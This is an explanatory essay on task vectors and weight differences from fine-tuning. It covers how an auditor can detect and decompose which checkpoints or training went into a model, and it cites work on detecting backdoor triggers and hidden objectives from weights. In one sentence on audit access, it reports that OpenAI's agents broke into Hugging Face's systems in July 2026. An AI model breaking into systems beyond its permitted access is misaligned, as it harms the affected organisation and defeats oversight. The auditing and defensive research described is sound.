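# Task vectors as signatures of fine-tuning: matching and decomposing a model's weight differences

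## Weight differences and what an auditor can ask of them

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. A large language model has billions of weights, arranged in matrices. Most organisations don't train such a model from scratch. They take a *base model*, already trained on a broad range of text, and train it further on something narrower, such as legal contracts, Python code, or examples of how to decline a request. This further training is called *fine-tuning*. It usually changes the weights only a little, and it keeps the shape of the base model, so each weight in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the same position in the base model.

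Anyone who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other, position by position. The result, called the *weight difference*, contains everything the fine-tuning did to the model. Anyone who has to vouch for a model that somebody else trained has reason to care whether they can infer the kind of fine-tuning data from the two sets of weights alone.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave such differences the name *task vectors*. They treated all of a model's weights as one long vector θ and defined

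τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base),

where a task means a dataset together with the loss function for training on it. It is convenient to keep their name for differences whose training task one knows, and to call the difference of a model under investigation simply a weight difference. Their own interest was in editing models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity scores, which raised the share of toxic text it generated from 4.8% to 57%. Then they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and the share fell to 0.8%. So a task vector can carry a recognisable behaviour, and a developer can put one into a model with either sign.

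A model with three weights is enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Weights | Minus the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) | |
| Law model | (0.53, −0.16, 0.10) | (0.03, 0.04, 0.00) |
| Medicine model | (0.50, −0.20, 0.15) | (0.00, 0.00, 0.05) |

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the law vector that is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and the medicine vector has the same length. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors compares their directions. It is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The law and medicine vectors have a cosine similarity of 0 because the two fine-tunings changed different weights. Suppose an unknown model has weights (0.56, −0.12, 0.10). Its weight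 difference is (0.06, 0.08, 0.00), which is twice as long as the law vector and has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with it. Cosine similarity does not depend on how far the weights moved, which is useful when nobody knows how strongly the developer applied a given piece of training.

Many developers fine-tune with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which restricts the form the change can take. LoRA learns two thin matrices B and A and replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, instead of adjusting every entry of W freely. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have about 131,000, less than a hundredth as many. Developers either ship B and A as a small separate file, called an adapter, or add their product to W. In both cases, the weight difference for that matrix is BA, often multiplied by a fixed scaling factor.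 The difference is zero for any matrix that LoRA did not change.

A deployed model may also descend from several fine-tuned models at once. *Merging*, in the definition that Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give, combines the weights of several trained networks into a single model without further training. In its simplest form the recipe is the base plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

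θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each λ is a *merge coefficient*. Adding one task vector to the base model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model it came from. In the three-weight model, adding 0.6 of the law vector and 0.8 of the medicine vector gives a weight difference of (0.018, 0.024, 0.040), and anyone with both task vectors could solve for the 0.6 and the 0.8. Surprisingly, real models keep working after such an addition, though this depends on the fine-tuned models sharing a base.

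### What the auditor holds

The auditor needs the deployed model's weights, the weights of the base it started from, and a *library* of known task vectors taken from that same base. Public checkpoints can supply many of these vectors. Ilharco and colleagues searched the Hub, Hugging Face's public site for hosting models, and found 427 checkpoints compatible with one version of the language model T5. Subtracting the base weights from each checkpoint gives a task vector. *WaXup* (2026) describes industry and open-source developers as continually fine-tuning hundreds of specialised adapters on top of a base checkpoint. An auditor can also make entries by fine-tuning the base on a chosen dataset. This takes compute but makes the label certain, whereas the label on a downloaded entry is only as reliable as its documentation. Documentation on the Hub is poor, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir,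 2026) cites a count in which over 60% of models named no parent.

The closest published match to this setting is Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which studies backdoors, hidden phrases that switch a model into misbehaviour. The auditor has the suspect's weights, a trusted base and a few ordinary fine-tunes of that base (five are enough), but has no examples of poisoned models and may not run the suspect. The ordinary fine-tunes show what normal looks like. Khilar took two clean, unrelated fine-tunes of one base, ranked every word fragment in the vocabulary by how strongly each weight difference acted on it, and found that the two rankings correlated at 0.78. Most of what the rankings measured came from the base model and would appear in any fine-tune. *SilentCall* (2026) likewise notes, about the size of the change, that fine-tuning always moves the weights,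 so movement alone is uninformative. A library audit therefore needs some models known to lack the entries it is looking for, as well as the entries themselves. Those models' scores form the *null distribution* against which a suspicious score has to stand out.

### Which checkpoint, which task, which mixture

An auditor with these materials can ask whether the deployed model contains one particular checkpoint. Suppose the library has a task vector from a model whose licence forbids commercial use. If the deployed model is a copy of that model, or a merge that includes it, then the weight difference includes that task vector, multiplied by some coefficient, as a term. Evidence for this is a *same-run match*, since it points to one training run and the checkpoint it produced.

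A *same-task match* is evidence for the weaker claim that the deployed model had the same kind of training as a library entry, but in a separate run, perhaps by another team with other data. Two runs on the same task produce different vectors, so a same-task match is the harder of the two to get. How similar the vectors are has to be measured by experiment.

A same-task match is easy to mistake for a same-run match, and in a dispute the mistake would be serious. Two firms can each train a model on medical questions without copying from each other, so a same-task match between their models doesn't support an accusation of copying. Failing to find a same-run match doesn't clear a model either. If an auditor searches for one known toxic fine-tune and doesn't find it, that checkpoint is probably absent, but the developer may still have trained on toxic comments in a separate run.

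An auditor can also fit the whole weight difference at once, by finding the coefficients on the library's vectors that bring their sum as close to it as possible. The part left over is the *fit residual*. A negative coefficient can be a finding too, since developers do subtract task vectors on purpose, as in the toxicity experiment. But the result always depends on what the library contains. Bin Adil and Aamir decomposed AlphaMonarch-7B, a public model descended from Monarch-7B. When the candidates included Monarch-7B, its coefficient was 1.000 and those of two decoys were roughly zero. When the candidates included only more distant ancestors, the fit divided the difference among them, with a coefficient of 0.44 on a grandparent. Their tool did not classify this result as a merge, but the coefficients alone look just like a merge recipe, even though nobody made the model that way.

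### Who can do the subtraction

The developer can use this method because it has the base model, the deployed weights and the checkpoints of its own fine-tuning runs, which make a library with reliable labels. It also has training logs for those runs, so the method is most useful to it for models that came from a supplier or a merge.

*SilentCall* proposes that model hubs compare each new fine-tune people upload with the base model it was built from. Anyone can make the same comparison for open-weight models by downloading the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir read only 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-parameter model, whose full file is about 15 gigabytes, and their comparison takes around two minutes on a laptop.

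RUSI (2026), the British defence and security institute, defines closed models as those reachable only through a programming interface (API) or a chat product. An auditor's access to these models depends on what the company grants. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (sending queries and reading outputs), grey-box access (some internals, such as the probabilities of words) and white-box access (activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune). They write that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also counts the weights and architecture as part of white-box access and, as of January 2026, described access to model internals as highly limited.

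Companies have since promised more, under pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the only outside investigation was by three researchers over six days. They could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The post, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists model checkpoints among the things assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"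 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI keeps control of the terms and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property.

A weight audit requires something narrower than any of these phrases describes. The evaluator must be able to compute on two full sets of weights, base and deployed, and a right to run checkpoints or read their activations does not provide that. The weights could still stay with the company. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders use some white-box tools without direct access to the parameters, and the company would need to release only a handful of lengths and cosine similarities. The evaluator would then have to trust that the company had loaded the right files.

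A user with only API access can't compute a weight difference, but a model's outputs carry some information about its ancestry. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues tested 41 public fine-tunes of two model families against the models they came from. For 37 of them, the probability that an unrelated model would produce such a strong signal was at most one in a hundred million. The test shows which model a fine-tune descends from, but not what it learned from fine-tuning.

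Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective and a team with only API access did not. The game supports weight access less than it seems to, because the successful team also had the training data. In Goyal and colleagues' own experiments, extra queries and compute helped more than access to the model's internals when estimating how unequally a classifier treats two groups. Here, the reason to give an auditor the weights is that they contain the evidence.

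### A wrong base, or none

All of this assumes the auditor subtracts the right base. Suppose that in the three-weight example the auditor mistakes the law model for the base of the medicine model. The subtraction gives (−0.03, −0.04, 0.05), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the medicine vector and −0.71 with the law vector. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the developer had removed legal skill from the medicine model, which never had any.

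Measuring a library from the same wrong starting point also makes unrelated entries resemble each other, because every entry then contains the same backward step from the law model to the true base. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, measured the effect on 176 language-model checkpoints from 16 families. They took a base, one of its fine-tuned children and a third model from the same family, and compared weight differences measured from the base with those measured from the child. From the base, the differences to the child and to the third model had a mean cosine similarity of 0.023, while from the child, the differences to the base and to the third model had a mean of 0.553. This follows from the geometry. If u is the child's true task vector and v the third model's, the two differences measured from the child are −u and v − u, which both contain −u. If u and v are perpendicular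 and equal in length, the cosine between these differences is 1/√2, or 0.71, as in the toy example. By the same reasoning, two unrelated fine-tunes measured from a third would have a cosine of 0.5, which an auditor could easily mistake for a strong match.

A grossly wrong base is less dangerous because it is easy to notice. Bin Adil and Aamir compared raw weights and found a cosine similarity of 0.998 between a compressed copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 and its original, against 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. One light fine-tune of Llama-2-7b scored 0.9998 against its base. If the weight vectors are about equally long, a cosine of 0.9998 means the weight difference is about 2% as long as the weights themselves, while a cosine near zero means it is about 141% as long. An auditor should notice a difference seventy times too long. A closely related wrong base, such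 as a sibling model or the next version of the same base, is easy to miss. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when a fine-tune matches both Mistral-7B-v0.1 and v0.3.

An auditor can often identify an unrecorded base model. Li and colleagues choose as the base the checkpoint from which the weight differences to the other family members point in the most different directions. Judged against the parentage declared on the models' public pages, this identified the base in 15 of 16 families using plain cosine similarity, and in all 16 using a variant that compares only the strongest directions of change. Bin Adil and Aamir picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models they tested, though they note that the test was small. Both methods work only if the true base is among the candidates. If a company fine-tuned from an unreleased internal checkpoint, an outsider can only subtract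 the nearest public relative, and the difference then mixes the fine-tuning with all the unpublished training before it.

A distilled model may have no base for an auditor to find. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from fresh weights, it shares no weight *lineage* with the teacher, because none of its weights descend from the teacher's. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes over another's weights, so under its definition such a student is not derived from its teacher, however similarly the two behave. Bin Adil and Aamir accordingly call distillation invisible to every weight-space method by construction. A student that starts from a known base is a partial exception, because it has an ordinary weight difference. That difference may reveal the kind of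 training the student had, but it will not contain a library vector from the teacher's own run. Tests on outputs do not need shared weights. *Stemma* (2026), which compares models by their responses, includes distilled models in its benchmark among the relatives that a provenance test should recognise.

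## Why fine-tuning differences can be added

Adding two task vectors to a base model often produces a model with both skills. There is no obvious reason why it should, because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, but researchers have partly explained it. Developers who merge models depend on this effect much more than an auditor does.

### The 2022 experiments

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, separately on eight image-classification tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits, traffic signs, makes of car and satellite photographs. They then added the task vectors for each pair of tasks to the base model. Across all pairs, the merged model's accuracy on each task averaged 98.9% of that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. With all eight vectors added, the best model reached 91.2% on the same measure. They chose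 the scaling coefficient for each sum using held-out data, so a developer who adds vectors at full strength should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

Subtracting a task's vector from the largest CLIP model lowered its accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Training the model to get the task wrong instead cut accuracy on the task to 3.9%, but it also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

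They also tried analogies. Suppose a developer wants a model that judges whether Amazon reviews are positive, but has labels only for Yelp reviews. The recipe is

τ(Yelp sentiment) + τ(Amazon text) − τ(Yelp text),

where the last two vectors come from training on the reviews without labels. With the language model T5-base this scored 92.7%, against 90.8% for the Yelp-trained model and 93.2% for a model trained on Amazon labels. With T5-large, and Yelp as the target instead, the gain was only 0.1 points. An auditor who decomposed such a model would find a negative coefficient on one of its ingredients, even though the developer had no wish to make the model forget anything.

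### Small changes add

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. For a small enough change τ, calculus gives

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀).

θ₀ is the base model's weights, and the gradient ∇f gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. If τ = τ₁ + τ₂, the last term splits into τ₁·∇f + τ₂·∇f, so adding both vectors changes the output by the sum of their separate effects.

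The approximation gets worse as the changes grow. For example, a simple network might multiply its input x by two weights in turn, a and b, to give the output a·b·x. Both weights are 1 in the base model, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. One fine-tuning raises a by 0.1, another raises b by 0.1, and each alone gives 1.1. Together they give 1.21, close to the 1.20 predicted by adding their effects. If each had raised its weight by 1, adding the effects would predict 3, but the actual output would be 4. The error is the product of the two changes, so making both ten times larger makes the error a hundred times larger.

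This is only half an explanation. If the medicine vector also changes the model's answers to legal questions, then adding it to the law vector spoils the law, however neatly the effects add. A developer needs each vector to leave the other task's inputs alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named this property *weight disentanglement*. For tasks whose inputs do not overlap, and coefficients αₜ within some range, it requires that

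f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is an input of task t, and
f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks.

The definition doesn't require linearity, since a vector may act on its own task's inputs in any way. One measure of how far a model falls short of the definition is how often the merged model and each single-vector model predict different classes on that vector's own task. In a small CLIP model, the predictions rarely differed near the base model's weights, but they differed more and more once both coefficients exceeded 1.

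Earlier researchers had suggested that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the linear formula describes the whole process. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying ordinary task vectors to the formula instead of the real network. They also tried *tangent-space training*, which fine-tunes the linear formula itself by choosing τ so that f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀) gives good answers. The table shows their results for a small and a large CLIP model on the same eight tasks.

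| Model and method | Accuracy with all eight vectors added | As a share of single-task accuracy | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Small, ordinary vectors in linear formula | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Small, tangent-space training | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |
| Large, ordinary | 85.1% | 88.8% | 18.0% |
| Large, ordinary vectors in linear formula | 75.2% | 90.0% | 12.1% |
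| Large, tangent-space training | 88.5% | 93.5% | 7.9% |

The linear formula scores 14 points lower than the ordinary network on the small model and 10 points lower on the large one, so CLIP fine-tuning isn't linear, and the nonlinear part of the network contributes to a merged model's accuracy. The formula keeps tasks apart better, as the second and third columns of figures show, and tangent-space training gets that benefit without the loss of accuracy. The advantage of tangent-space training shrinks as models grow, and the developer has to deploy the linear formula in place of the ordinary network, which takes some extra computation. Tangent-space training can produce models that merge well, but it can't explain why ordinary models do.

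Pretraining seems to be part of the reason fine-tuning differences can be added. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the small model from random weights, it reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as no training.

### Features that add, and a proof for a small case

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked inside the network, at the features (the numbers each layer passes to the next). They took two models fine-tuned from one base on different tasks and mixed their weights in proportions α and 1 − α. At every layer, the mixed model's features were close to the same mixture of the two models' features:

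f⁽ˡ⁾(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αf⁽ˡ⁾(θ₁) + (1 − α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₂).

They called this *cross-task linearity*. It applies to task vectors because θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂) is halfway between θ₀ + 2λτ₁ and θ₀ + 2λτ₂, so the merged model's features should be roughly the average of those two models' features. This held for image models and T5 models with λ = 0.4. To test whether averaged features are useful, they averaged the features of two single-task models partway through the network and passed the result through the remaining layers of the base model. The combined network could do both tasks.

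In a small image network, longer pretraining improved the approximation, which fits the result from random weights. The similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks had little effect.

Cross-task linearity seems somewhat at odds with the table above. If it held exactly for the base and all the models around it, the network would be linear in its weights there, and the linear formula would lose no accuracy. Presumably the errors are too small to notice when comparing features but large enough to lower a classifier's accuracy by ten points. Zhou and colleagues derive a version of weight disentanglement from cross-task linearity, on the unproved assumption that the property carries over along a chain of models. Their theorem gives a sum with one term per task, but it doesn't guarantee that each term vanishes on the other tasks' inputs, which is what a developer needs.

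In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that addition works in one nonlinear case, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each input is a string of tokens, some carrying the task's pattern, some carrying its opposite, and the rest irrelevant. The label depends on which of the two is more common. The correlation α between two tasks is the inner product of their patterns, which ranges from −1 to 1. The merged model is θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂.

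The proof requires a wide enough network, large enough training batches, a bounded step size and enough training steps. Under these conditions, the merged model has low error on both tasks if α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant. Making λ larger than necessary raises the error on the first task. λ has to be about 1 for unrelated tasks but can be smaller for related ones, because the first vector already helps with the second task. If α is negative, no value of λ gives low error on both. Subtraction works for unrelated and opposed tasks, but for related ones only if the correlation is weak. This is the clearest available account of when addition should work, but it covers a one-layer model with one pattern per task, which is much simpler than a deployed language model.

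Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that, for disentanglement to hold, different tasks would have to rely on different internal features of the base model. Within the linear approximation, they prove that this is sufficient and that it would make the weight-matrix columns serving different tasks perpendicular to each other. In a CLIP model, they found column angles tightly clustered around 90 degrees. I consider this weak evidence, since columns of several hundred random numbers are also nearly perpendicular.

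They concede that real tasks share features, so they add a penalty called OrthoReg to the fine-tuning loss. It pushes the columns of each matrix's weight change towards being perpendicular, and they report that models trained this way merge better under several methods. Researchers still only partly understand why ordinary fine-tunes add as well as they do, and *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes the mechanisms as "poorly understood".

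### Where addition fails

Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for handwritten digits and satellite photographs and found that raising the fine-tuning learning rate lowered accuracy more for the sum than for either model alone. They suspected that this explained some of their uneven results with other people's checkpoints from the Hub. A higher learning rate tends to move the weights further, and larger moves made the prediction fail in the two-weight network above.

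Merging models trained on conflicting tasks fails for a different reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained image models to tell odd digits from even ones, using red and green digits. In one pair of datasets, the colour usually given to odd digits in the first was usually given to even digits in the second. The best merge scored 79.5% and 62.5% on the two datasets, 17 and 34 points below the separate models. When colour in the second dataset was unrelated to whether a digit was odd or even, the losses were only 3 and 6 points.

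Adding fine-tuning differences can fail much more severely in language models. In *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) merged four fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for mathematics, code, general knowledge and safety. Plain addition averaged 15.45 out of 100 over seven scores, with 0.00 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. When they merged three fine-tunes of the 7-billion-parameter version, for mathematics, code and following instructions, plain addition averaged 67.71 and beat all seven established merging methods in the comparison. The two experiments differ in model size, number of tasks and choice of tasks, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference in results.

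*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that adding fine-tunes can fail even with only two tasks. A sum of two fine-tunes trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, kept one task and lost most of the other, scoring 44.7%. Sums of LoRA fine-tunes did about as badly, at 46.7%, while sums of fine-tunes that made only rank-1 changes (the simplest a matrix can undergo) reached 73.6%. The suggested cause is that the two tasks share an input format, so a change that responds to the format affects both, which is a failure of disentanglement. Each condition was run only once, so the exact figures could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

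### Weights add whatever the model does

These failures don't affect the subtraction. However badly a plain merge performs, θ(merged) − θ(base) = λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … by construction, apart from rounding when the developer saves the file. The four-way Qwen merge could not write a working program, but its weights still contained the code vector at the coefficient the developers gave it. An auditor with all four vectors could solve for the four coefficients, as long as none of the vectors is a linear combination of the others.

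A plain merge adds weight differences by definition. Whether the resulting behaviours also add is an empirical question that depends on the tasks. Identifying the ingredients requires only that the weight differences add, so an auditor doesn't have to decide whether CLIP is linear or whether cross-task linearity extends to the latest language models. The equation no longer holds when a merging method trims or drops entries before adding, and such methods are a more serious problem for an audit than anything in the theory of disentanglement.

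The guarantee doesn't extend to models that developers made by further training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on law and then continues on medicine. The weight difference is

τ(law) + [θ(law, then medicine) − θ(law)].

The law vector appears in full, so a same-run match is possible unless the later training moved the weights back. But the term in brackets comes from a run that started at the law model, so it differs from the library's medicine vector, whose run started at the base. If the developer instead trained once on a mixture of law and medicine, neither library vector is a term in the difference, and any resemblance to them is only a same-task match.

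### Changes that leave behaviour alone

A weight difference can also contain directions that have little or no effect on what the model does. In the two-weight network, raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, almost the original output of 1. Raising both by 0.1 is an equally large weight change, but it gives 1.21.

Liu and colleagues show that, in the linear approximation, one task's vector τ leaves the model's outputs on another task unchanged exactly when τ·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x of that other task. They use this condition to analyse interference between tasks, but it applies to any set of inputs. For any such set, a task vector can be split into a combination of the gradients on those inputs and a part perpendicular to all of them. To first order, the perpendicular part has no effect on the outputs for those inputs, but it still contributes to the vector's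 length and to every cosine similarity an auditor computes.

This can produce a match even when the suspect model lacks the fine-tuned behavior. In the two-weight network, let the library vector be (0.15, 0.05), which raises the output from 1 to about 1.21. It splits into (0.10, 0.10), which accounts for nearly all of the increase, and (0.05, −0.05), which barely changes the output. A suspect model that contains only the second part has an output of 0.9975, so in practice it behaves like the base, but its weight difference still has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the library vector.

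A large model has many such directions. A test set of 10,000 questions, with one output number recorded for each, gives at most 10,000 independent gradients, while a model may have seven billion weights. Ilharco and colleagues in effect tested this by adding random vectors of the same length as the real task vector, as a control. In GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic text stayed at 4.8% and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. In the largest CLIP model, accuracy on the eight tasks fell by about 4 points, compared with 46 when they subtracted the real vectors.

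The direction of a fine-tuning change is not random, however. Plain gradient descent builds the change out of gradients on the training data, so as long as the linear approximation holds, no part of the change is perpendicular to all of them. Adam can introduce such a part because it rescales each weight's update separately, and rounding can too. The one-layer proof by Li, Zhang and colleagues also shows that a developer can delete the small rows of a task vector in one of the matrices and keep all the guarantees, but rows that small would contribute little to a match anyway. These results don't establish how much of a real task vector is inert.

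A match in weights is therefore evidence of where a model came from, but only indirect evidence of how it behaves. Evidence of origin may be enough in a licence dispute, because using someone's checkpoint is still copying even if the copied part has no effect on the model's behaviour. An auditor who finds a toxic fine-tune in a merge must still run the merged model to show that it is toxic.

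## How similar the weight differences of related and unrelated tasks are

Suppose an auditor compares a suspect model's weight difference with a library vector for medical questions and gets a cosine similarity of 0.15. To tell whether this is a match, the auditor needs to know how similar the library vector is to the weight difference from an unrelated fine-tune, and to that from a separate fine-tune on medical questions. Researchers have measured the first similarity more often than the second.

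### Different tasks

Ilharco and colleagues compared the task vectors of their eight CLIP image tasks and found most pairs close to perpendicular. The exceptions were tasks that need similar skills. The vectors for MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs, some of which show numbers) resembled one another, as did those for EuroSAT and RESISC45 (both satellite images). Adding the MNIST vector alone can also improve accuracy on SVHN.

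Liu and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tunes of a mid-sized CLIP model on the same eight tasks and described several pairs as highly similar. The two descriptions may not conflict, because the digit and satellite groups account for four of the 28 possible pairs. The OrthoReg penalty made the vectors clearly more perpendicular, so the similarity of two task vectors depends on the training method as well as the data.

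Cosines between the weight differences of fine-tuned models are almost always far above chance. Two random directions in a space of N weights have a typical cosine of about 1/√N, which is 0.00009 for a model with 120 million weights. Even a cosine of 0.05 is hundreds of times larger than that.

McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, measured this similarity for two specialists trained from the language model Qwen3-8B. They were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps to complete a user's request. One specialist trained only on the easiest tasks and the other only on tasks at the next difficulty level. Both used LoRA with rank 16 (B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows) on 252 matrices.

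The cosine between the two task vectors was between 0.06 and 0.10. For comparison, McClendon measured pairs of random adapters with the same shapes, which scored below 0.0001 whether or not they had the same distribution of strengths as the trained ones. Two checkpoints from a single run scored 0.78 to 0.81. The two task vectors are therefore nearly perpendicular, but their small similarity is not due to chance.

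It's less clear where the similarity comes from. The specialists had the same base model, training recipe, apps and way of issuing commands. There was no third specialist from an unrelated field, so the shared direction could come from AppWorld or from something this recipe does to Qwen3-8B on any task. An auditor's null distribution should therefore consist of other real fine-tunes, because random vectors are too easy to exceed in similarity. McClendon also had only one pair of specialists, with one run each.

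The same experiment shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on *which* weights changed. The two specialists changed about 65% of the same weights by more than a small threshold, mostly because LoRA modified the same matrices in both. On those shared weights, the two changes had the same sign 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The closer a library's task vectors are to perpendicular, the harder they are to mistake for one another, and the easier it is to separate their coefficients in a decomposition. For example, if the law and medicine vectors have a cosine of 0.1, the checkpoint that produced the medicine vector scores 1 on medicine and 0.1 on law.

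### Separate runs on the same task

Whereas vectors from unrelated tasks should differ, two runs on the same task should produce similar vectors if they are to be matched. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models* (2023). Gueta, Venezian and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model with about 120 million weights, on twelve text-classification datasets, using 20 random seeds for each. The seed determined the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. An algorithm then sorted the task vectors into twelve groups by cosine similarity, without using the dataset labels. It grouped them by dataset with 98% accuracy, and nine of the twelve groups were perfect.

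They also compared vectors from different datasets for the same task, using several datasets for each of three tasks: judging sentiment, identifying topics, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). With five seeds per dataset, sorting the vectors into three groups recovered the task with 90% accuracy.

In another test, they trained models on samples of 200 to 3,000 examples from nine of the datasets. The vectors grouped by dataset rather than by sample size. This suggests that an auditor who can use only a small sample of a dataset can still make a useful library entry.

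But grouping can work well even when the cosines are low. If every pair from the same dataset scored 0.15 and every other pair scored 0.05, an algorithm could sort them perfectly. Grouping was also easier than an audit because the algorithm received the correct number of groups, every vector belonged to one of them, and all the runs shared a training recipe. In an audit, the suspect model may have had training that no library entry represents, under a recipe the auditor doesn't know.

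Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned three CLIP-type models with LoRA on EuroSAT and on DTD, a collection of texture photographs. They ran each combination of model and dataset with three seeds, which changed both the starting adapter and the order of the training batches. Across the 18 pairs of runs on the same task in the same model, the cosine between the weight differences was only 0.14 to 0.24.

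The runs had nearly the same effect on behaviour, even though their weight changes were mostly different. Park and Cho recorded how much fine-tuning changed the model's match score for each pair of image and class description, and these changes had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97 between seeds. Comparing weights can therefore understate how similar two runs are in behaviour. Inert directions can have the opposite effect, making the weight changes look more similar than the behaviour they produce.

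| Comparison | Model and training | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random adapters | Shapes from Qwen3-8B, LoRA | below 0.0001 | McClendon |
| Two difficulty levels of one benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning with LoRA | 0.06–0.10 | McClendon |
| One task, different seeds | CLIP-type models, LoRA | 0.14–0.24 | Park and Cho |
| Two checkpoints of one run | Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning with LoRA | 0.78–0.81 | McClendon |

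At these values, a library entry accounts for very little of the weight difference of a suspect model trained separately on the same task. A vector with cosine c to a weight difference can account for at most c² of the difference's squared length. For c = 0.2 that is 4%, which leaves 96% in the residual even when the entry is for the right task. The auditor therefore can't recognise a same-task match by a good fit. Instead, the entry has to score higher against the suspect model than the other entries do, and higher than it scores against unrelated fine-tunes.

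Weight differences from different tasks may be only slightly less similar than those from the same task. McClendon's two specialists had a cosine similarity of up to 0.10, while the lowest same-task value was 0.14. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different kinds of model. A better test would compare the cosine between EuroSAT and DTD runs with the cosine between two EuroSAT runs, using the same model and LoRA settings.

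An auditor who can afford more training can improve the odds by averaging several runs on the same task. Suppose each run's vector has length 1 and consists of a part common to all runs on that task and a part peculiar to the run, with the peculiar parts perpendicular to each other and to the common part. If two runs have cosine c, then the average of k runs has a cosine with a new run of

c / √(c + (1 − c)/k).

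With c = 0.2, one run gives 0.20 and an average of five gives 0.33. Averaging more runs can't raise this above √0.2, or about 0.45. Real runs won't fit the assumption exactly, and averaging also strengthens anything the library runs share for other reasons, such as a common training recipe.

The low cosine between seeds makes it easier to tell whether two models come from the same fine-tuning run. If separate runs on one task score about 0.2, a suspect model that scores 0.8 against a particular checkpoint probably wasn't trained independently on similar data. An auditor would still have to rule out that the developer reran a published training script with the same data and seed, which could produce a very similar vector without copying any weights.

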